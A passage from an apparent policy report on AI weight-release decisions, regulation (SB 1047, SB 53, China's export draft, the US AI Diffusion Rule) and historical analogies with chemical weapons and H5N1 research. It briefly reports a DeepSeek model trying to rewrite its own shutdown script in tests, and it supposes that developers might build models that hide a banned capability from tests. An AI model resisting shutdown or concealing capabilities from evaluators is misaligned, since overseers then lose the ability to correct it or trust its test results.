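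The negotiations had already made the secretive Soviet Union more open. It first insisted that inspections be voluntary, but its position began to shift in the mid-1980s. In October 1987, its army showed foreign diplomats a range of chemical munitions at the Shikhany test site. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies, which also had secrets to protect, pressed for limits on the inspections. Under the resulting ban, governments disclosed far more about their weapons than they had before.

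Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still cheated. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, Libya's new government declared chemical munitions that he had hidden from inspectors. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018, including in the chlorine attack on Douma that killed 43 people.

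Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in 2017. In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state. A Novichok agent also poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

Victims and a change of government revealed most of this. Inspectors could then confirm which chemicals the attackers had used, but routine visits to declared sites had not found the hidden weapons. The treaty also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member had ever used this power, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

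The ban did not start these secret programmes either. Syria had built its arsenal before joining, and Soviet chemists had worked on Novichok agents in secret since the 1970s. But the prospect of a treaty may have influenced the design of the Novichok agents. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who exposed the programme in the early 1990s, said one aim was to make weapons from ingredients that inspectors would mistake for ordinary industrial chemicals. AI developers could similarly try to design models that keep a banned capability but pass tests for it.

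### Bird flu research: scientists who wanted to publish

The 2011–12 dispute over H5N1 bird flu involved researchers who intended to publish their work. H5N1 has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between humans. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's sent its paper to *Nature*.

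In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments, including the methods and the specific mutations. The board could not compel anyone, but the journals delayed both papers. Leading flu researchers also agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

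The board reconsidered in March 2012, after the researchers revised their papers and explained the risks more fully. Nobody had found a practical way to give the sensitive details only to scientists who needed them. The board unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the methods and mutations included. Fouchier had to obtain an export licence from the Dutch government before publishing.

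The official recommendation clearly caused the withholding, since both groups had tried to publish. Other scientists went without the details for about half a year. Later restrictions led to a different kind of secrecy. The US government stopped funding many such experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017 under a new review system. In 2019, *Science* reported that officials had approved further work by both groups without announcing it or publishing the reviews.

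### Where the comparison with AI fails

Weapons programmes were rarely public even before they were banned. The Soviet Union had no open biological weapons programme that a treaty could drive into hiding, whereas many AI developers publish their weights today. The Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat is therefore good evidence that a large organisation can conceal a violation for many years, but poor evidence about whether developers that now publish their models would stop releasing them under a ban.

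The nuclear and bird flu cases come closer, because governments and scientists changed what they did in the open. But in both cases the authorities objected to the open activity itself, as they would under a ban on release. None of the cases shows people who had worked openly continuing in secret after the work itself was banned. If the argument is right, a ban on AI development would have this effect, and a developer that once published its weights would build a forbidden model and hide it.

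AI weights are also much easier to copy and hide than older weapons. Deleting a file of weights, unlike destroying a chemical shell, may leave identical copies elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. It cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Training a model that uses those innovations takes far more computing power, so a full AI programme would still be easier to find than a small experiment.

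Model weights are also harder to keep secret than a weapons programme because they are easy to copy. The Soviet defector of 1989 could describe the weapons programme but not bring it with him, and Soviet leaders denied his account for more than two years. An employee who leaked a model's weights would give outsiders the banned model itself. Governments that had tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere could move their next tests underground, but a developer cannot make published weights secret again.

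Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike, and that states will not let inspectors study code that could reveal other military or commercial secrets. They suggest that governments restrict harmful behaviour instead of capabilities, even though the damage may occur before anyone can respond.

Their argument applies much less to open-weight models, because rivals already have the weights, so testing them reveals few additional secrets. Governments may therefore find it easier to start with open models, as Loke and Casper propose.

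## Have AI developers withheld open models because of regulation?

Since 2024, AI developers have faced several laws and draft laws that could make publishing model weights legally riskier. In that time, some have delayed open models, barred people in certain countries from using them, or kept their best models closed. They also had safety and commercial reasons for these decisions, so the timing alone does not show that regulation was the cause.

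### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the model down. They also could not have released a model, or used it for anything beyond training and testing, if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass deaths from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

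SB 1047 was closer to a ban on release than a ban on development, since a developer could lawfully build a hazardous model and test it privately. The bill applied to both open and closed models. But *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cited it as an example of proposals to limit the distribution of open models.

The bill would have been harder on open developers in practice. They would have remained responsible for versions of their model that other people had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A careful developer would have had to assume that someone would strip out the model's refusals. Many critics also feared that developers would have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, which is impossible. Legislators amended the bill so that this duty covered only copies under the developer's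 control.

Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, partly because they expected it to discourage open release. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made the same prediction in August 2024. Wiener replied that the bill covered only the very largest models and that the amendments had dealt with open developers' main complaints. The fine for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. The fine for later violations could reach 30%.

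Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. The prediction about open models was therefore never properly tested. Meta kept publishing models while the bill was pending, releasing Llama 3.1 405B in July and Llama 3.2 four days before the veto. But Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the bill's threshold, so the bill gave Meta little reason to withhold it.

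California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown duty and developers' responsibility for other people's versions of their models. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework. Fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

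American companies have continued to publish model weights since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites Muse Glimmer, an open Meta model that can run on a personal device, and a July release by the start-up Thinking Machines. These releases are weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done, because SB 53 lets a developer publish any model as long as it meets the reporting requirements.

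American developers also lost their lead in open models even though SB 1047 never became law. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI and proposes a legal "safe harbor" for open weights in the United States. Legal worries may have held some American developers back, but the bill is a weak explanation for such a large change.

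### Licences that exclude Europe

In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, it did not license the multimodal versions to people living in the EU or companies based there, although they could still use products that others had built with them. The text-only versions had no such restriction. Meta repeated the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025.

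The main dispute was about personal data. Meta wanted to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024, the Irish regulator that supervises Meta under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, asked Meta to pause. Meta still planned to release the multimodal models in Britain, which has almost the same data protection law, because it considered British regulators more predictable. Meta was also lobbying for looser European rules, and withholding a popular product put pressure on European politicians. But without the regulation, Meta would have had little reason to withhold the models from the EU.

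Tencent, a Chinese technology company, goes further in its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video-generating model it published in December 2024. The licence excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea without explanation. All three have strict privacy laws, and the EU and South Korea have also passed general AI laws. Tencent probably wanted to avoid the cost and risk of complying, but this is a guess.

The Llama exclusion is the best evidence that legal risk can change how a company releases a model. Meta offered the same model on different terms in different places at the same time, and gave regulation as the reason. But neither Meta nor Tencent made the weights private. Researchers elsewhere could download and test the models, and a European who obtained a copy could still have run it, though in breach of the licence. The rules concerned data and compliance, so a developer gained nothing by hiding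 what its model could do.

A company can avoid a rule by excluding one region only if the rule is regional. Under a worldwide capability ban, Meta would have had no region outside the ban where it could publish the weights, and it might have kept them private instead. The licences cannot show whether it would have done so.

European regulation has not stopped European developers from publishing model weights either. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, four months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Earlier that year, before those duties applied, it had kept a smaller model, Mistral Medium 3, closed.

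### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It postponed the release in June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the researchers had done something unexpected that was worth the wait. In July, Altman postponed it again for more safety tests because the release would be irreversible.

OpenAI then fine-tuned gpt-oss under controlled conditions to carry out malicious tasks, trying to make it as dangerous as possible, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel. The company concluded that the model was no more dangerous than existing ones, open or closed, and published the weights on 5 August. Other people have since produced hundreds of versions without the safeguards, which is the situation OpenAI had tried to simulate.

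No law required these tests. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve the model, because releasing an open model weaker than those of its Chinese competitors would have embarrassed it.

The release date is also evidence against a regulatory explanation. The AI Act's duties applied immediately to general-purpose models released from 2 August 2025, but developers had until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. If OpenAI had been trying to avoid European regulation, it could have published the weights a week earlier.

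OpenAI had its own policy on dangerous capabilities, with thresholds above which a model needed strong safeguards before release. Because safeguards on downloaded weights are easy to remove, the policy worked somewhat like a private ban on openly releasing models above those thresholds. OpenAI tested the model and then published it. But unlike a developer under a legal ban, it faced no legal penalty if outsiders later proved it wrong.

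### Z.ai's GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and sold access to it immediately, but held back the weights for two weeks. The company said it needed the time to test and strengthen the controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

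Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws in software. It wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and that the gains were largest in turning flaws into working attacks. That makes the safety explanation plausible. A delay could give the partners time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the model, although two weeks is short for that. The delay could not make the weights permanently safe, and Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used them.

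Z.ai kept publishing other models during the delay. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported on 27 August that the company had published GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that users had been testing under another name. The full model's weights followed the next day. This sequence does not fit a general order against open releases. Z.ai could have delayed the full model because it was worried about the model's hacking ability, or because it wanted to profit from its flagship for longer.

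The delay gave Z.ai two weeks as the only host of its best model. Subscriptions cost $18 to $168 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot waited almost as long, eleven days, before publishing Kimi K3, so a short period of exclusive hosting may make commercial sense even when a model raises no special safety concern. The announcement was also good publicity. On the same day, Z.ai opened a website listing more than 2,400 security flaws that it said its models had found.

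The licence suggests that money mattered too. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model, including sell access to it. The new model does not have this licence, according to *GLM-5.3*, a German news report (Cornelißen, 2026). TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The price of free") describes a wider change in which Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, are changing their open-source licences so that they can charge. A new licence may bring in revenue, but it would do little to stop a criminal from using the weights.

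Pressure from Beijing is another possible reason for the delay. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed, with companies including Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Z.ai may have wanted to look responsible before officials decided, but there is no direct evidence that the talks caused the delay.

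China did not issue its draft export rules until 16 October, seven weeks after the weights became public. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the rules would exempt technologies that developers had already released as open source. A company that expected such an exemption would have had a reason to publish sooner. Safety testing, with some commercial benefit, remains the most likely explanation for the delay.

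### DeepSeek's limits on its strongest models

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, published a standing policy that requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

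DeepSeek can follow the normal procedure for open release if a model is weaker than the strongest open model in an area. If the model matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek will test it without safeguards, take steps to reduce the risks and seek approval from its ethics committee. If the model matches the leading closed models in even one area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if an analysis shows a documented safety margin below the critical threshold. DeepSeek could therefore sell access to its best model while keeping the weights private.

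This is the closest any of these companies has come to the behaviour the four-step claim predicts, because a capability limit can lead directly to private weights. The policy also refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But DeepSeek gives misuse as its reason, and it plans to look for dangerous capabilities itself before outsiders can. If it withheld a model, the public would rely partly on the company's word, since DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full safety analysis for the top tier.

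The policy is too new to show how many models DeepSeek will withhold. DeepSeek's motives are also uncertain. About a week before the policy, Concordia AI had found that one of the company's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% of tests with them. The government's proposed export rules were also pending.

### Closing models for commercial reasons

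A developer can move away from openness without a new rule, as Meta's changes of policy show. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models and said that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not depend on selling access to its models. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence. On an earnings call the same day, he also wondered whether publishing very large models mostly helped competitors.

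By then, Llama 4 had disappointed many users, and Meta had spent billions of dollars on a new AI lab. In April 2026, it launched the lab's first model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. New regulation explains little of this. A week before Zuckerberg's letter, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that encouraged open models, and California had not yet passed SB 53. Meta did not give up open release altogether, and later published Muse Glimmer.

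Other developers struggle to make money from free models. Hedlin notes that some open-weight laboratories report difficulty raising money because investors expect less profit from a model whose weights are free. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each offer both closed and open models, according to The Straits Times.

Open release can also be profitable, and regulation can make it more attractive. In June 2026, the American developer Anthropic suspended its two most advanced closed models after the US government barred foreigners from using them. Shortly afterwards, Z.ai announced the full release of GLM-5.2 and its share price jumped, the South China Morning Post reported. The shares were already rising quickly, and investors had other reasons to buy them. But the restriction gave customers a reason to prefer open models, because it showed that a government order could cut off a closed service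 overnight, while nobody could switch off weights they had already downloaded.

### Does regulation explain these decisions?

The evidence that regulation has made developers keep weights private is weak. Meta's European licence is the strongest case for a regulatory effect, but Meta kept the weights public. The confident predictions about SB 1047 were never tested. Government pressure may have influenced Z.ai's and DeepSeek's decisions, but safety and commercial motives could also explain them.

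None of these cases provides evidence that a developer kept weights private because outsiders might prove that its model broke a rule. OpenAI and Z.ai had the most obvious reasons to worry about dangerous capabilities, and both published their weights after a delay. Webster (2026) similarly notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases continued in China despite speculation since January 2025 that the government would force developers to close their models.

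These cases are evidence against the broad claim that any threat of regulation leads developers to close their models. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about capability bans, because neither OpenAI nor Z.ai risked a penalty merely for building a model with a banned capability. Public cases may also understate the effect, because a company that delays a promised model has to explain the delay, while one that quietly decides never to release a model may leave no public record of the decision.

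## Are the Chinese and US governments restricting the release of powerful models?

China and the United States have both begun to control who may receive or use powerful AI models, but most of the restrictions so far do not apply to open release. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would cover its largest models, with a simplified licence for developers who publish their weights. The United States exempted open weights from an export rule it issued in 2025. In 2026, it restricted closed American models and considered banning open Chinese ones.

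### China's talks with AI companies

Starting in June 2026, Chinese officials met privately with AI companies to discuss restricting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Reuters reported on the talks in July. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a later Reuters story, reports that the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the restrictions under discussion also covered unreleased models.

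One idea was to limit foreigners' downloads of model weights while still letting them use the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Such a limit would probably have worked as a ban on releasing the weights of the models it covered, because Chinese users who downloaded them could pass them on to foreigners.

### What the October draft covers

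On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

The draft would restrict a large AI model if it meets any one of three conditions, as Rong (2026) explains in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* ("No getting away: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"):

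- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A model can easily meet one condition and miss another. Developers commonly estimate training computation by multiplying six by the number of parameters used for each token (a short piece of text) and the number of tokens in the training data. A model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters for every token would reach the limit of 10^26 operations after about 8 trillion tokens. But many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. The draft would still restrict a 2-trillion-parameter model for its size if it used 50 billion parameters at a time and trained on 30 trillion tokens, even though its training would need only 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the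 limit.

Of the three tests, only the top-ten test concerns what a model can do, and it's relative. A model could drop out of the top ten because competitors released better ones, without becoming any less dangerous. Officials would also struggle to apply the test to an internal-only model, since nobody outside the company could compare it with others.

The draft would control some models regardless of their size. It would restrict models trained on "important data", a category in China's data security law, and prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", a stricter category that covers matters such as national security and vital parts of the economy.

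It would also restrict advanced agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The thresholds include breaking a task into at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents at once or choosing among at least 200 outside tools, each with a required level of accuracy or success. The prohibition would cover high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work.

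The draft catalogue comes closest to a capability ban in one rule, which would prohibit exporting technology for AI-driven generation and "mutation" of malicious code. Mutation means rewriting the code, for example so that security programs no longer recognise it. Exporting AI-assisted technology for finding security flaws would only require a licence. Because both rules apply to exports, a Chinese company could build a model that writes malicious code and still comply if it kept the model in China.

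### What the draft leaves out

In a published interview, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the main question was whether restricted technology moved from China to another country. If a foreign customer uses a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API (which lets the customer's software send requests to the developer's servers), the weights stay with the developer, and the export rules do not apply. Small versions that run on a user's own device are also exempt.

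Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export. The developer can get an automatic licence to install the model in its own overseas cloud, but a foreign bank that wanted a private copy would have to wait while the developer applied for an ordinary licence.

The controls do not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says would let companies export almost as soon as they file. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) ("China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power") put both provisions directly under its headline.

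One temporary rule took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue comes into force. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreign party, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. When they register, they must give the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value, requirements that fit a sale better than a public download.

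### How the tests apply to Kimi K3 and its successors

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the limit of 2 trillion. The company unveiled it on 17 July, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). The controls would not apply to the model's weights, because Moonshot published them that month, long before the draft appeared.

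Now suppose Moonshot has an unreleased successor of the same size. The draft would restrict it because of its parameter count alone, but Moonshot could sell access through an API without a licence. It could also publish the weights under an automatic licence, and the foreign bank in the earlier example could then download them. The draft would therefore make it easier for Moonshot to publish the weights than to sell a private copy to one foreign customer.

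Rong applied the tests to several existing models. The table adds the hypothetical successor.

| Model | Parameters | Weights public? | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Exempt because already public |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion | Yes, in an open version | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes | Exempt, despite a top-ten rank |
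| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | No | Restricted |
| Unreleased successor to Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | No | Restricted, with an automatic licence for publication |

On 21 November, six days after the comment period closed, People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) ("Chinese models lead the global open-source ecosystem as downloads pass 10 billion") reported that Moonshot had recently published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3. The newspaper called it the world's largest open model by parameter count. If so, it has at least as many parameters as Kimi K3, and the draft's size limit did not prevent its release.

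DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered without difficulty by 23 October and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* (2026) ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?"). Yuyuan Tantian is a state-media account and was defending the policy, so it had reason to pick cases that went smoothly, and it did not name the models. Still, two leading developers registered within a week of the announcement, which would be surprising if officials were using registration to block open releases.

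### Is China closing the door?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, interprets China's controls as a sign that the government is moving to restrict the release of powerful models. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing is only showing that it can restrict them.

The July talks support the first view. Officials considered keeping the strongest models at home, and the October draft would give them the legal means to do so. They could remove the automatic licence for open releases, or reserve it for weaker models, without designing a new system. In July, Gradient Flow advised businesses to stop assuming that every future Chinese open model would be released worldwide with downloadable weights, though it did not expect such models to disappear.

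Officials' actions since then fit Thorbecke's view better. After discussing limits on downloads, they wrote a draft that makes publication easy, and Chinese developers kept publishing. Webster had observed that open releases continued despite repeated predictions of a crackdown, and that was still true in November. The government also has reasons to keep allowing them. People's Daily celebrated more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models and reported that Chinese models had led weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, for 29 weeks in a row.

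Yuyuan Tantian made an argument for openness that resembles the first step of the four-step claim. It wrote that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer. Publishing the weights lets more research institutes and governments do that testing. The account therefore argued that safety does not require a few companies to hold all the most powerful models. It did not discuss whether developers might avoid publishing because so many people could test their work.

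The payoff example from earlier in the report shows why a licence affects developers differently from a ban with penalties. In that example, publishing a model was worth 60 to the developer and keeping it closed was worth 40. Suppose that applying for a licence costs 1 and that officials refuse with probability q. After a refusal, the developer can still sell access to the closed model, so applying is worth

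(1 − q) × 60 + q × 40 − 1 = 59 − 20q

This is more than 40 unless the chance of refusal exceeds 95%. A developer that wants to publish should therefore almost always apply for a licence, even if it expects a refusal. Under a ban with penalties, it would have to publish first and might be punished years later if someone found a forbidden capability. Licensing can reduce openness, but mainly because officials refuse licences, and much less because developers fear being caught.

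The prohibition on malicious-code technology could change this. The weights of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's model for finding security flaws, are already public, so they are probably exempt. But a successor might be even better at turning such flaws into working attacks. Z.ai could get an automatic licence to publish it if officials regarded it as a large model with some hacking ability, but could not publish it if they decided that its weights contained prohibited technology. Two lawyers who took part in consultations on the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that their main concern now was whether clearer operating guidance would follow. A cautious developer might keep such a model closed until that guidance came.

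### The American export rule that exempted open weights

The United States had written a similar exemption almost two years earlier. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that later appeared in the Chinese draft. It barred developers from transferring those weights to "non-trusted actors" (Axios, *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China*, 2025). The rule also covered weights that foreign developers had trained on American chips.

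The US AI Diffusion Rule did not apply to open models. Officials judged that the economic and social benefits of these models outweighed the threat, according to Caixin Global (2025). The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, since a foreign government would gain little from obtaining them. Each release of a new strongest open model would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule controlled.

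Under this rule, a developer would have needed a licence to install a very powerful closed model in a restricted country, but not to publish the same weights worldwide. This gave developers a legal incentive to release models openly, the opposite of what the four-step claim predicts for a capability ban. But the incentive was probably too weak to change many decisions, because a company that earns its money from a closed model would be unlikely to give the weights away to avoid a licence application. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so we don't know how developers would have responded.

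The exemption depended on a judgment about the models of early 2025. Officials might have decided differently if they had thought a new open model could help someone build a biological weapon. The rule is good evidence that a government can control closed weights while leaving open ones alone, but weak evidence that it will keep doing so as models become more dangerous.

### Restrictions on closed American models

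In mid-2026, the US government restricted top closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's centre for commercial development reported in its 22 June issue that the US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic suspended both. By 6 July, the bulletin was reporting that the department had withdrawn the order.

Washington's restriction cut off foreign customers of Anthropic's models, who had access only to a service and never held the weights. The later Chinese draft would exempt this kind of access, so foreign customers could keep using even the largest closed Chinese models over the internet.

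The episode made open models more attractive to foreign customers, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 about a month later. The order helped Moonshot's case for open weights but did not cause the release, since the company must have begun work on the model long before.

In the payoff example, greater demand for open models would make a capability ban less likely to push the developer into keeping its weights private. If the extra value of publishing rose from 20 to 30, the developer would switch to private weights at a penalty of 50 instead of about 33. Governments that restrict closed services may therefore strengthen the commercial case for open release, though nobody has measured by how much.

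### A possible American ban on Chinese open models

Kimi K3 also worried the US government. Sputnik's *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026) cites a 20 July Axios report that the Trump administration might move to ban leading Chinese models. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in portraying American policy as anxious, but other publications described the same debate. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models* (Feng, 2026) links Washington's concern to the growing use of Chinese open-weight models overseas.

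Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of violating American export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop the model. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary from late July, noted that neither company had publicly addressed the allegation. If true, the allegation would be a reason to punish Moonshot or enforce the chip controls better, but it would not show whether the model itself is dangerous.

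The commentary argued that a ban would backfire by putting American researchers at a disadvantage while developers in other countries kept using the models. A ban also would not remove a cybersecurity threat, because attackers elsewhere could still download the weights. Defenders use Chinese models too. When OpenAI's prototype broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its response.

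These objections are strong if the purpose of a ban is to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, but weaker if it is to stop American companies from depending on a rival's technology or to protect American developers' sales. A domestic ban could do both of the latter even if the weights remained on the internet. But many American companies would have opposed it. Nearly 200 start-ups urged the government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models, according to a Chinese statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

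An American ban would still let Chinese developers publish their models, but they could gain less from doing so if they lost access to a large market. The American public might also learn less about Chinese models if US researchers had to stop testing them. Lawmakers could prevent that by exempting research, and the ban would not affect testers in other countries.

### Hazard control and rivalry

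Both governments say they want to prevent harm, and both want to win an economic and military competition. A rule designed mainly to prevent harm would be strictest where misuse is easiest, so it would restrict publishing dangerous weights at least as tightly as selling one copy to a known customer.

By that standard, most of China's draft looks like competition policy. It is stricter about private sales than open release. Its top-ten test singles out the country's most competitive models, and it covers chip design and solar panels as well as AI. The ministry's spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. Removing them makes sense if the goal is to protect a commercial lead, but an old technology for writing malicious code might still be dangerous.

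The failed sale of Manus, a Chinese-developed AI agent, helps explain the government's concern. According to Rong, the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks of the deal becoming public, and in April 2026 they prohibited it, for reasons that had little to do with criminals downloading a model. Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. The October registration rules cover this kind of deal, in which technology developed in China passes to a foreign owner.

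The prohibition on malicious-code and pathogen technology is different because it concerns hazards directly, although it would also deny useful tools to rival governments. The spokesperson said that hostile groups could use malicious-code technology to attack critical infrastructure or get past national security defences, and that it could endanger humanity as well as China. Pathogen technology would be prohibited for reasons of public health and biosecurity.

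Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the Chinese approach with American controls that sort countries into friends and rivals. China's thresholds apply to every destination, but the draft would give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization extra support for some technology exports.

American policy is just as mixed. Supporters of the AI Diffusion Rule spoke of national security and of winning the technology race, and a senior official told Axios that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of China's and "every minute counts". Such a lead is worth protecting for competitive reasons, but it could also give companies and governments time to prepare for a dangerous capability before rivals have it. The June order on Anthropic's models restricted access by nationality, so it could keep a foreign spy or hacker away from them, but not an American criminal.

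The two governments do cooperate on some hazards, through their commitment on nuclear weapons and the AI dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. But rivalry could affect such talks. According to the July commentary, a ban on Chinese models would undo progress in safety discussions with Beijing. Such a ban would also make it harder to carry out Loke and Casper's plan to start with open-weight models.

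### Secret state programs

Most public information about government AI concerns commercial or open models that agencies have adapted. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. That June, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, available only to people working in classified settings. The public cannot test these models.

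Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers in China linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama. Reporters learned of it from a paper the researchers had published. Anyone could examine the original Llama model, but not necessarily the military data the researchers added or how the army used ChatBIT, if it did.

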